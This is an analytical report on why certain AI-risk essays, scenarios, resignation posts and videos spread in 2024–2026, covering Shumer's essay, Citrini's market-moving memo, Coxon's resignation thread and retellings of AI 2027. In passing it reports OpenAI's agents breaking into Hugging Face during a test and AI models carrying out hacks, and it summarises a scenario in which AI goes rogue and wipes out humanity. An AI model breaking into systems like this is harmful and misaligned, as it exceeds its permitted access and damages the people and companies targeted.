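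X began as a place for very short messages, many of them links to other websites. It raised its limit from 280 characters to 4,000 in February 2023, 10,000 that April and 25,000 in June, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023) reported that in October its owner, Elon Musk, advised users to post long texts directly on X because "links don't get as much attention". A 5,000-word essay usually has nearly 30,000 characters, which exceeds even the 25,000-character limit. Shumer used Articles, a separate format with headings and images.

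X had opened Articles to everyone with a Premium account only a month earlier, on 7 January 2026, after reserving the format for its most expensive subscription, according to PPC Land (2026). Nine days later X more than doubled the money it shares with authors and began to base payments on how often Premium users saw a post in their home feed. In *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), X also said it might give Articles more weight than short posts, and it offered $1 million for the top Article of the next payout period. The contest had ended before Shumer posted, but the new payment rules still applied.

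An Article is easier to read than a linked essay because someone who likes the opening can tap once and read on without leaving the app. Anyone who reposts it also shares the whole text. X has a commercial reason to keep people reading on X. Very long texts on subjects other than AI could also spread there that winter. A self-help article by the blogger Dan Koe reportedly drew about 170 million views in January, twice as many as Shumer's essay.

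It is less clear how much X's policy helped. The company announced that Articles might earn more, not that the feed would show them to more people. Social Media Today explained that the feed selects articles by engagement, which would favor an essay that people argued about, whatever its format. Only X could estimate how many views Shumer would have had if he had instead posted a link to the longer version on his own website.

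Substack gives an author a more dependable start than X because it emails new posts to subscribers, so reaching the first readers doesn't depend on an algorithm. X's Articles had no email delivery when PPC Land compared the two in January. But strangers still have to find a Substack post through a link or a recommendation. TBPN Digest noted that many writers used both, publishing free pieces on X to attract readers to a paid Substack newsletter. Citrini's essay also spread on both platforms.

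### Criticism of Shumer, and his replies

The most detailed objection came from Fortune's own AI editor. In *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, Kahn (2026) argued that coding is a poor guide to other professions because software can be tested automatically. Bad code may fail to run, but there is no equivalent check for a legal brief or a treatment plan. Even measuring AI's performance in those fields is difficult. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, human experts agreed with each other's assessments only about 71 percent of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. Kahn still expected AI to transform knowledge work by 2029, so he and Shumer disagreed about how quickly and completely the change would happen.

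Others complained about what Shumer had left out. He cited METR's time horizons, but Gary Marcus told Kahn that Shumer hadn't mentioned the 50 or 80 percent success rates behind them. Few businesses want a system that fails one time in five. Kumar checked the essay claim by claim in *Something Big Is Being Sold* and concluded that almost nothing in it was a lie, but that Shumer had taken real data and removed the caveats. Removing them is a serious fault in a forecast, but it probably helped the essay spread, since caveats are a large part of what makes writing "for nerds" tiring to everyone else.

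Shumer replied that even a 20 percent chance of such disruption would justify a warning. That is a reasonable defence of writing the essay, but he didn't present the disruption as a 20 percent chance. The essay's closing section is headed "What I know", and he tells readers that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term. He was more careful on TBPN the day after he posted. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he thought AI could do a junior lawyer's document work but wouldn't argue in court for years, and that partners might thrive.

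Many people also suspected a sales pitch. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, mocking a "guy who sells AI tools" for telling everyone to buy them. OthersideAI does sell an AI writing assistant, HyperWrite, but the essay recommends ChatGPT and Claude instead. Shumer's interest extends beyond HyperWrite, since he invests in AI companies, including the chipmaker Etched, and the essay invites readers to follow him on X for advice about new models.

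Shumer's record made the suspicion worse. In 2024 he promoted Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model, and independent researchers couldn't reproduce its results. The model appeared to be a wrapper around Anthropic's Claude, according to *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*. Shumer apologised and admitted he "got ahead of himself". The episode is a good reason to distrust his descriptions of what AI can do for him, which are the essay's main evidence, but it has less bearing on the claims that readers can check elsewhere.

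The last complaint was that AI had written the essay. Shumer agreed that it had helped. He gave Claude a collection of articles, told it where he disagreed with them and had it interview him for more than an hour. He then wrote a first draft and used Claude again for criticism and wording. He argued that if the result got millions of views, it was clearly good enough. Megan McArdle of the Washington Post similarly argued that an AI-written text able to convince so many people was itself evidence of disruption. The view count suggests that AI can help write something compelling, but it is not evidence that the essay was accurate.

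### A memo from June 2028

Citrini's essay came out on Sunday, 22 February, twelve days after Shumer's. James van Geelen, who wrote it with Alap Shah, was already well known. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, calls him the top finance writer on Substack. Van Geelen, a former paramedic, had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025. Shah suggested the question and wrote two companion pieces.

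"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" takes the form of an ordinary Citrini research memo dated June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI and profits rise. But machines don't buy anything, so the extra output is "ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts without reaching households. Laid-off workers spend less, companies respond by cutting costs with more AI, and unemployment reaches 10.2 percent.

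Meanwhile, AI agents start shopping on people's behalf. They avoid the card networks' fees of 2 to 3 percent and compare every price, which ruins businesses that had relied on customers being too busy or bored to look elsewhere. The damage then reaches lenders as software companies default on private loans and mortgage defaults follow.

*AI 2027* used an invented company, but Citrini used real ones, including DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express, so an investor could see at once what the story would mean for shares they owned. Citrini tried to limit the alarm by stating in the preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, that "what follows is a scenario, not a prediction".

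Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, amplified the essay on X with gloomy comments of his own, according to TheStreet Pro. At 11:30 on Monday morning, Fortune published Lichtenberg's summary, which called the essay viral and didn't mention share prices.

Less than an hour and a half later, Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, was trying to explain the day's stock market losses to clients. He wrote in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) that people were blaming Citrini, a firm he had never heard of before that day. He hadn't been able to get the essay and was relying on news articles about it. Newsquawk, a news service for traders, reduced the essay to a few figures and a list of vulnerable sectors.

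That evening, Bloomberg's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* (Vlastelica and Ford) led with the market falls. It quoted Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, who was amazed that the market had withstood real bad news but fallen sharply over "a literal work of fiction". It also quoted a co-founder of DoorDash, who had replied to Citrini on X, agreeing that "the ground is shifting underneath our feet". By Wednesday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

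The falls made the essay news for people who had no interest in a newsletter's views on 2028. Reporters could cover them without deciding whether the economics made sense. Sosnick is one professional who clearly learned of the essay because of them. On Tuesday, james22 posted the link on an investors' forum, and another member replied that "everyone and their brother" had read it the day before. A third joked that it was easy to tell who used Twitter or Substack.

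Estimates of the views on X for Citrini and Shah (2026), *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, range from 16 million to more than 22 million, the figure Baseline Crypto gave. Ruohang Feng, who translated the essay, had heard of more than 20 million in a day. These figures exclude people who opened the essay on Substack or in their email, and they don't separate views before Monday's falls from those after. Fortune (2026) described the essay as similar to Shumer's in reach and tone, but Shumer's had about four or five times as many views on X.

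### Testing the causal claim

Several things happened at once that Monday. President Trump had raised a new across-the-board tariff from 10 to 15 percent over the weekend. Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. The author Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. These are the main falls, from Vlastelica and Ford, Barchart and The Edge Singapore:

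| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Explanation in the press |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| Datadog | More than 11% | General fear of AI disruption |
| Capital One | More than 8% | Citrini |
| American Express | More than 7% | Citrini |
| DoorDash | More than 6% | Citrini |
| Mastercard | More than 5% | Citrini |
| A fund of software companies | 4.8% | Citrini, Anthropic and Taleb |
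| S&P 500 index | 1% | Tariffs and AI |

IBM's fall, its worst in a day since 2000 and the most striking number in many reports, is poor evidence of the essay's influence because Anthropic's announcement directly concerned IBM's business. The fall in software shares is also ambiguous evidence, because they had been falling in waves since Anthropic released a set of workplace plugins on 30 January (SiliconANGLE, *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues*, 2026).

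The fall in payment and delivery stocks is the best evidence that Citrini's essay moved the market. They fell five to eight times as far as the index, and neither the COBOL announcement nor a general tariff explains why investors would single them out. But investors had spent weeks looking for the next companies AI might hurt, and had already sold insurance brokers, wealth managers, estate agents and logistics firms. They might soon have sold card companies without the essay, which may have identified stocks to sell rather than caused the fear.

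Sosnick recorded that share futures fell overnight but recovered somewhat, and that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose. That doesn't fit neatly with investors reading the essay on Sunday and selling on Monday morning. The essay may have mattered mainly once it had reached traders through the news and through each other, or commentators may have used it afterwards to explain the fall, because they have to give some reason for every bad day. Minute-by-minute prices for the companies in the essay would help to distinguish these explanations. Bloomberg's phrase "partly caused" is about right, since on the available evidence Citrini's essay probably deepened the losses in payments and delivery, had little to do with IBM's, and was one of several influences on the index.

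The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, the 1938 radio play whose imitation news bulletins supposedly convinced Americans that Martians had landed. Citrini's memo looks like market research, just as the play sounded like news, and both began with a label that latecomers could miss. The comparison is also a reason for some caution, because many historians now think that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic and that their coverage made the broadcast famous.

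### Rebuttals as a source of reach

Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, published a reply within three days under almost the same title, changing 2028 to 2026. Members of the investors' forum enjoyed a paragraph that mocked the idea that a hypothetical Substack post could predict years of job losses when economists struggle to predict employment two months ahead. However, the post's preface had already disclaimed that certainty.

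The more important disagreement is about where the money goes. Lichtenberg's Monday summary argued that when AI makes goods cheaper, people can buy more, and their spending creates new kinds of work. Farming once provided 30 to 40 percent of American jobs and now provides 2 to 5 percent, but the decline did not cause permanent mass unemployment. KJP, a forum member, thought such arguments missed the point, because the warning was about a rough few years, and the economy could go through those and still be healthy in fifty years. The farming example supports KJP as well as Lichtenberg, since that change took generations.

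These replies made the essay better known. A large trading firm answering a newsletter was newsworthy in itself, and Fortune covered it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* copied Citrini's title, preface and format to reach the opposite conclusion, so readers need to know the original to fully understand it.

Shumer's critics were equally helpful in spreading his essay. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* encouraged people to read the essay, then explained what was wrong with it. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommended it and quoted it at length. Fortune published Kahn's rebuttal a day after the essay. On 20 February it published another, by Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who agreed with Shumer that AI was completing complex tasks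 at record speed but disagreed with almost everything else he wrote.

The running count on X shows roughly how much the rebuttals added there. *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026) gives the figure for 19 February.

| Time | Views on X | Responses by then |
|---|---|---|
| An early count | 33 million | Praise and insults on X |
| Wednesday 11 February | 50 million | Fortune's version, Coogan's rebuttal |
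| Wednesday evening | More than 60 million | Interviews with Shumer |
| Thursday morning | 73 million | More press coverage |
| 19 February | More than 80 million | Kahn's rebuttal and many others |
| 28 February | 85 million | Chilson and Frazier's rebuttal |

By the time Kahn's article appeared on Thursday afternoon, the essay already had at least 86 percent of the 85 million views it would have at the end of the month, so all later responses, friendly or hostile, can account for at most 12 million. The long rebuttals mostly resulted from the essay's popularity on X rather than causing it. Hostile posts on X, however, appeared almost from the start and could have helped the essay spread, because an angry reply counts as engagement just as a kind one does.

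Rebuttals probably did more to spread the essay elsewhere, where they reached people who never saw the post. They also changed what those people learned about it. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman describes reading the essay in bed with a tightening chest before finding out about Shumer's record. Anyone who first heard of the essay through Nahman's newsletter would have got the alarm and the reasons to doubt it together.

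### Compared with a planned launch

Shumer and Citrini each posted a complete, free essay to an existing audience. Both essays are much shorter than *AI 2027*. At 250 words a minute, Shumer's takes 20 minutes to read and Citrini's 28, so people could finish either in one sitting, while others were still arguing about it. Both essays are about jobs and savings, which many people already worry about.

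Posting an essay directly is fast and takes few resources. Shumer went from a family weekend to an essay with tens of millions of views in under a week, whereas *AI 2027* took more than a year and hundreds of reviewers. Shumer thanked three reviewers. More reviewers might have noticed that his essay cited METR's figures without their success rates, though a cautious reviewer might also have cut some of what made the essay popular.

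An author who skips the embargo gives reporters no time to prepare. Sosnick had to comment on an essay he hadn't read, and Fortune promoted Shumer's argument one day and rebutted it the next. Fortune also dropped the caution of Citrini's preface, running a Monday headline that had van Geelen warning of "the 2028 AI crisis nobody sees coming". A planned launch doesn't prevent this, as Kokotajlo found when newspapers kept featuring 2027, but it lets the author explain the caveats before the first article appears. In April, introducing an unrelated report from the Strait of Hormuz, Citrini (2026) mentioned that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, though "only semi-credible ones".

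## Timing around model releases and public events

Shumer posted his essay five days after OpenAI and Anthropic released the models it describes. An author who has promised a newspaper and a podcast a particular date can't react that quickly. Such an author can still choose the date and may get lucky with it, and in hindsight it is easy to confuse good planning with luck.

### How outside events affect a launch

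A new AI model lets readers test a claim. Someone who reads that AI can build a whole app from a description can pay $20 and try it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a similar effect on a much larger scale in 2023, when many people saw such systems for the first time and AGI stopped being an abstract idea for him. He expected each new generation of models to get a bigger reaction, because most people hadn't followed the trend and would be surprised.

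The test can also go badly for the author. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* agreed with Shumer that the February models were a significant improvement, but reported that Anthropic's coding tool had made basic mistakes three times that day. Nobody would leave a tool that unreliable to work alone for four hours. Even when the test goes well, a working app is weak evidence that AI will replace lawyers within five years, although it may make that forecast easier to believe.

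Public controversy helps in a different way. When AI is already in the news, editors want somebody to explain it, so a reporter who would usually ignore a 165-page forecast may be glad to talk to its author. Readers also have a reason to care about an argument they would otherwise have put off reading.

Larger news can also crowd out a launch, since front pages have limited room and most people will only read so much bad news. The risk is probably greatest when the larger story is unrelated to AI, such as a trade dispute, because it takes up reporters' time without making readers curious about superintelligence.

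### Six launch dates

| Document | Date | Days since the last major model release | Other large news |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 4 June 2024 | 22 (GPT-4o) | AI insiders' warning in the New York Times, the same day |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | 9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | US tariff announcement, the day before |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | 10 February 2026 | 5 (GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6) | A safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic, the day before |
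| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" | 22 February 2026 | At most 17 | US tariff increase, the same weekend |
| *Europe 2031* | June 2026 | Not counted | G7 talks |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 9 July 2026 | Not counted | Open letter from AI company employees, the same month |

Which releases qualify as major is a judgement call. The last two documents have no release count because nobody can use a chatbot to test a story about European politics or a proposal for the American and Chinese governments.

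A short gap between a model release and a document's publication is weak evidence of good timing. If major models come out once a month, a randomly chosen day has about a one in six chance of falling within five days of the last release. If they come out every two weeks, the chance is more than one in three. Many forgotten essays must also have appeared soon after a release. It is more useful to ask what the authors had arranged before the event and whether they could have known it was coming.

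### Planned and lucky timing

On the day Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the New York Times reported that a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Kokotajlo, had accused the industry of recklessness and asked for the right to warn the public. The shared date was most likely a coincidence. Patel had probably recorded his interview with Aschenbrenner 11 days earlier, so the essay's launch was already well under way, and the group's open letter and the newspaper's reporting must have taken time too. Aschenbrenner and the group had former colleagues in common and could have known each other's plans, but there is no sign that they coordinated.

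The wider controversy certainly came at a convenient time. In May, OpenAI had broken up its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, after both of its leaders resigned. Aschenbrenner had belonged to that team, and Patel introduced the team with the words "may it rest in peace". Aschenbrenner couldn't have planned the break-up, and although he could have hurried to publish while people were still talking about it, there is no evidence that he did.

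*Situational Awareness* spread during a lull in model progress, and GPT-4o, the most recent major model, did little to support its argument. Patel objected in the interview that no model in the past year had significantly surpassed GPT-4, and that the new one was still nothing like a co-worker. Aschenbrenner agreed that things had been quiet since 2023. A reader who tried the newest chatbot might well have come away less convinced.

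*AI 2027* had worse luck. It came out on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 5 percent that day. The clash was an accident, since the authors had evidently settled on a date around then before they knew how large the tariff story would be. The Times had photographed them on 27 March, Patel had already recorded his interview, and Lifland had run out of time to correct a graph, which suggests a firm deadline. Trump had advertised the tariff announcement for weeks, so they could have avoided it, but only by rescheduling with both the newspaper and the podcast. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten gives no reason for the date.

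Tariffs did take some of Douthat's and Hard Fork's attention away from the launch. But the prepared coverage gave it some protection, because an article a technology columnist has already written doesn't need a reporter on the day. Time also helped, since roughly four-fifths of the site's users in 2025 arrived after the first few weeks. An essay like Shumer's, which got most of its views in two days, has less chance to recover from a bad week.

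Shumer wrote his essay because of the model releases of 5 February. It is about what those models could do, and he wrote it within five days. He couldn't have scheduled this months ahead, but he deliberately published while the models were new. An author with no press arrangements can respond to events that an author with an embargo can only hope will happen near the publication date.

The Citrini essay came at a convenient time because investors had already spent weeks looking for companies that AI might ruin. The tariff increase that weekend was a coincidence. *AI 2040* again had a planned publicity campaign. Axios received an exclusive, and four days after publication Kokotajlo appeared for two hours on *The Diary of a CEO*, a popular interview podcast. The episode's summary (Bartlett, 2026, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks*) opened with the $2 million that Kokotajlo had given up by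 leaving OpenAI and a 70 percent chance of human extinction, and mentioned the new scenario only later.

### Three resignation posts

Resignation posts are easier to compare than scenario documents because several researchers have announced on X that they were leaving the same few companies, each with a warning about AI, and X counts views the same way for every post.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Jacob Coxon's post reached so many more people than those of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, who had also left AI companies. Leike, who co-led the superalignment team at OpenAI, explained his departure in May 2024. Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Coxon, who was 27 and had previously trained models at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after a few months there.

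| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 May 2024 | 9 February 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | 150 million in two days |
| Main warning | OpenAI had put products ahead of safety | The world was in peril from several crises | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" |
| Latest major model | 4 days old | 4 days old | OpenAI had presented one the week before |
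| Newspaper exclusive | None known | None known | Wall Street Journal |
| Public support from colleagues | Partial agreement from OpenAI's chief executive | Little or none | Several named researchers |
| Opposition to data centres | Barely an issue | Growing | A majority |

Leike's figure probably accumulated over two years, so a count after two days would make the gap with Coxon even wider. Sharma is the better comparison because X's method of selecting posts may have changed between 2024 and 2026. X displayed Coxon's post about 150 times as often as Sharma's over the same length of time.

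All three researchers posted soon after a major model came out, so release timing doesn't distinguish them. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) described X as the place where people who make AI news also argue about it, but that was true for Sharma too. Coxon didn't have an established audience or unusual seniority. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, noted that it was Coxon's first post ever, while Leike had been much more senior.

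Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry. In 2024, few people had an opinion about data centres. Polls found majority opposition to them in February and March 2026, and in September 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Electricity prices seem to have bothered people most, with 77 percent worried about them. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction that summer.

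This is a reasonable account of why politicians listened, but it doesn't fit the view counts well. Opposition was higher when Sharma resigned than when Leike did, yet Sharma's post had fewer views, though over a shorter period. Shumer's essay fits even less well. It appeared the day after Sharma's letter, when opinion was only beginning to turn, and had 65 million views within two days. A post about AI could evidently reach tens of millions of people without most people firmly opposing data centres. Worrying about an electricity bill is also very different from sharing a warning about extinction, although people who already distrust an industry may be readier to believe the worst of it.

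Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Most of this political response came too late to explain the post's reach. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the count above 110 million on 9 September, the day after Coxon posted, which is about two-thirds of the 169 million that paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) recorded on the 13th.

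Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to pause AI development the week before the warning, according to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Coxon, which To Vima republished. The warning therefore didn't prompt the bill, although Lichtenberg also counted Sanders's work on it as part of the response. The bill may have prepared people for the warning.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon. Axios said Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and paddo thinks such confirmation was the main reason for the post's reach, because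 companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike at the time that the company had a lot more to do. Agreement from inside AI companies also wasn't new in September, because more than 1,100 of their employees, including Anthropic's co-founders, had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI development if necessary. Hubinger's reply was different because he put a number on the chance that everyone would die and still worked at the company in question. It also started a second argument, about whether he had blundered or was advertising Anthropic's importance shortly before its stock market flotation.

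Hubinger's reply probably mattered a lot, but its effect is hard to measure because people were already sharing the post. An hourly view count would show whether growth sped up after the reply. A comment from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came too late to explain the post's spread. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but the post already had 169 million views by that morning.

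Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which understates the difference in wording. Leike's best-known line, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma's letter was cryptic. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reported that the letter blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI. Anybody can understand Coxon's accusations without knowing what a safeguards team does. Coxon accused two companies by name of endangering the reader's life, and wrote later in the thread that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

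The repost counts are inconclusive. Sharma's letter had about 5,000 reposts from a million views, or one for every 200, while Coxon's had 164,000 from 169 million, or one for every 1,000. People who saw Sharma's letter were about five times as likely to repost it, but most of them were probably already interested in AI, and repost rates tend to fall as a post reaches a wider audience. A fair test would compare the first million views of each. Blunt wording wasn't sufficient by itself, since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had for years put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

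Gizmodo pointed out that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before posting the thread. Sceptics cited by paddo say the article came out 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert suspects that Coxon had also told AI safety groups in advance and asked for help, which he regards as normal practice rather than a conspiracy.

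A first-time poster has few or no followers, so someone else had to show the post to people at the start. The exclusive and the early shares can explain how it got noticed, but they don't explain 150 million views well. *AI 2027* had a New York Times article, a popular podcast and a famous blogger on the same day, and it reached far fewer people. Hinton also announced his departure from Google in a Times interview, and his warning became well known without causing a similar reaction.

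On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Lambert thinks that this result, along with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test, had made more people feel they should care about AI. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the ground had since dried out.

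The break-in is the more convincing part of this explanation, because most people can understand why an AI that attacks a company is alarming, while few can follow a proof about fluids. The Journal's article also mentioned recent hacks by AI models and OpenAI's statement that its latest model was AGI, but not the mathematics. Neither Leike nor Sharma had a comparable event to point to. Still, the break-in had been public for weeks, and other warnings about AI in that period reached much smaller audiences. Two days before Coxon posted, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for "extreme caution" and a coordinated slowdown.

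There are only three posts, and they differ in at least six ways, so it's impossible to isolate one explanation. The most plausible is that an unusually blunt accusation got an organised start and then a startling endorsement from inside the company, at a time when recent events made it easier to believe. Hostility to data centres probably contributed more to the political response than to the view count. Coxon had planned the interview and chosen the day, but he couldn't have counted on Hubinger's reply, and Lambert thinks that nobody, including Coxon, expected the post to spread so widely. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, one of the world's most popular podcasters, happened to come out the same day.

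## Videos, translations and political readers

Judging by view counts, most people who know the story of *AI 2027* probably never opened its website, and many of them got a version that differed from the original. Video makers, journalists and bloggers shortened the story, left out the Chinese spies or set the end of the world several years later.

### The story on YouTube

*We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) retold the scenario in about 35 minutes on AI in Context, a YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours had just started. The video came out on 9 July 2025, three months after the scenario. 80,000 Hours expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported in March that it had recently passed 10 million.

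The team made the video in nine weeks, for about $50,000 plus 450 hours of staff time. The presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor and the producer came from film, which gave the video a more cinematic look than most YouTube explainers. It opens in the actual summer of 2025, with companies selling AI versions of all kinds of products, including toothbrushes, and then moves into the scenario's timeline. It adds expert interviews and ends with resources for viewers who want to help. The title leaves out 2027, the year that had caused the authors a lot of trouble.

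The video spread slowly at first. On its third day it had 178,000 views, about 2 percent of its December total, whereas Shumer's essay got most of its views in two days. 80,000 Hours announced the video in a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers, but only 4 percent of views came through links on other sites and apps, though that figure may miss some links pasted into private chats. Even so, most viewers evidently found the video through YouTube's recommendations and search. People who came across it there were more likely to click on it than the early audience, many of whom came from the newsletter.

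80,000 Hours credits the video's success partly to its opening, its presenter and constant testing of titles and thumbnails. The subject may have mattered more. The same team's next video, about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and held viewers for longer, but had only 2.7 million views by December. It had come out three months later, though both videos were gaining views slowly by that point. The YouTuber Mithuna also got about eight times her usual audience with a video about *AI 2027*. But these are successes that people noticed, and nobody has counted the videos about the scenario that flopped.

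The average viewer watched 29 percent of Floyd's video, or about ten minutes, so most people probably left before the ending. Some effective altruists complained that the video lacked important caveats, above all that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses. Kokotajlo seems to have accepted the video as a fair summary. When he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host played its audio to explain his forecast.

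Habryka didn't name the video with about 4 million views. It may be BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), which came out on 1 August and did unusually well for the channel. Another candidate is a 37-minute video by the channel Species. The organisers of a discussion called *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?* suggested that people prepare by either reading the report or watching one of the summaries, including those by Species and 80,000 Hours.

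The BBC World Service told the story in an eight-minute video illustrated with AI-generated scenes. It kept the race with China but left out the theft of OpenBrain's model, one of the main events of the original plot. Gary Marcus, who had reviewed a draft of the scenario, appeared as the critic. He liked how vivid it was but thought it extremely unlikely to happen soon. Larsen, a co-author, described the slowdown ending and warned that even in that ending a tiny group of people would hold a frightening amount of power. His comments came near the end of the video, after the narrator had described humanity's extinction.

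The BBC video also changed the date. In the original race ending, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, as Lifland confirmed to AXRP. The video moved this to the mid-2030s, with one chapter titled "Humanity is wiped out in 2035". Its description says that AI will go rogue in 2027 and cause extinction "within a decade". Three days later, Kanchwala (2025) wrote about the video for an Indian newspaper in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* and said the scenario predicted extinction by 2037, probably after adding ten years to 2027. The following January, The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, also gave the date as the mid-2030s.

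The authors might not have minded much, since Lifland told AXRP that they had no strong views about exactly when the takeover would happen. They thought humanity would have lost control by the end of 2027 anyway. But the mistake shows how little the original text helps to correct errors once people are summarising summaries.

### The price of attention

80,000 Hours put the total cost of Floyd's video, including staff time, at about $160,000. People had watched 1.4 million hours of it by December, so each hour watched cost about 11 cents. *AI 2027* cost roughly $750,000 and people spent about 745,000 hours on its website in 2025, or about a dollar an hour. The video looks nine times cheaper per hour partly because 80,000 Hours didn't have to pay for the research or invent the plot.

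The video's cost per hour watched looks low partly because so many people watched it. If it had reached 50,000 views, the most its makers expected, with the same average watch time, each hour watched would have cost about $20.

In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare many channels in this way. They were inspired by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share that people watched, then divided by the cost, including the value of unpaid work. For Floyd's video, 8.9 million views × 35 minutes × 29 percent gives about 90 million minutes, close to the 84 million that 80,000 Hours measured.

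They then adjusted the minutes for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much they agreed with that message. By this measure, good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Advertising an existing video on YouTube or running a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, excluding production costs.

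The gap is large enough to remain despite large errors in the data, but the ranking of individual channels could change. Where creators hadn't supplied data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched a third of each video. One creator replied that people watched an average of 12 percent of his most popular podcasts. He also said they had undercounted the viewing time for his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. With his own figures, he scored 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch agreed that the data probably contained mistakes but defended the cost figure because it included weeks of work the creator had done for free.

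The adjustments are harder to defend or attack because they are mostly personal judgements. 80,000 Hours also has to guess, and it puts the value of an hour of watching at between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour reading its website. If the same were true of the *AI 2027* website, Floyd's video would be worth from less than 1 percent to 60 percent as much as the time people spent on the site in 2025.

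People have still used these estimates to decide what to fund. Mox planned to pay twenty people to make AI safety videos and other content for three months, and justified the programme with a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure is an average over existing channels, and twenty beginners could easily do worse.

### China without China

Chinese versions appeared even sooner than the videos. Less than a day after the launch, the technology publication Xinzhiyuan posted a long article on the messaging app WeChat under the headline "Doomsday Timeline is Here!". Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper, a news site, then carried it. The article included photographs of Kokotajlo and Lifland, graphs from the report and a month-by-month timeline. It also quoted Farhadi's and Roose's doubts, presumably from Roose's New York Times article.

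Xinzhiyuan's timeline didn't mention China. In the original scenario, China starts taking the AI race seriously in mid-2026, brings its researchers together around a company called DeepCent, and steals OpenBrain's best model the following February. Xinzhiyuan told its readers that AI would automate coding and then surpass human researchers, but not that a race between two governments was the main reason nobody stopped it.

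Other early versions treated the subject differently, and most had tiny audiences when researchers checked them in April 2025:

| Version | Where | Views | What happened to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Unknown | Left out of the timeline |
| A question asking what people thought of the forecast | Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 | Users discussed it openly |
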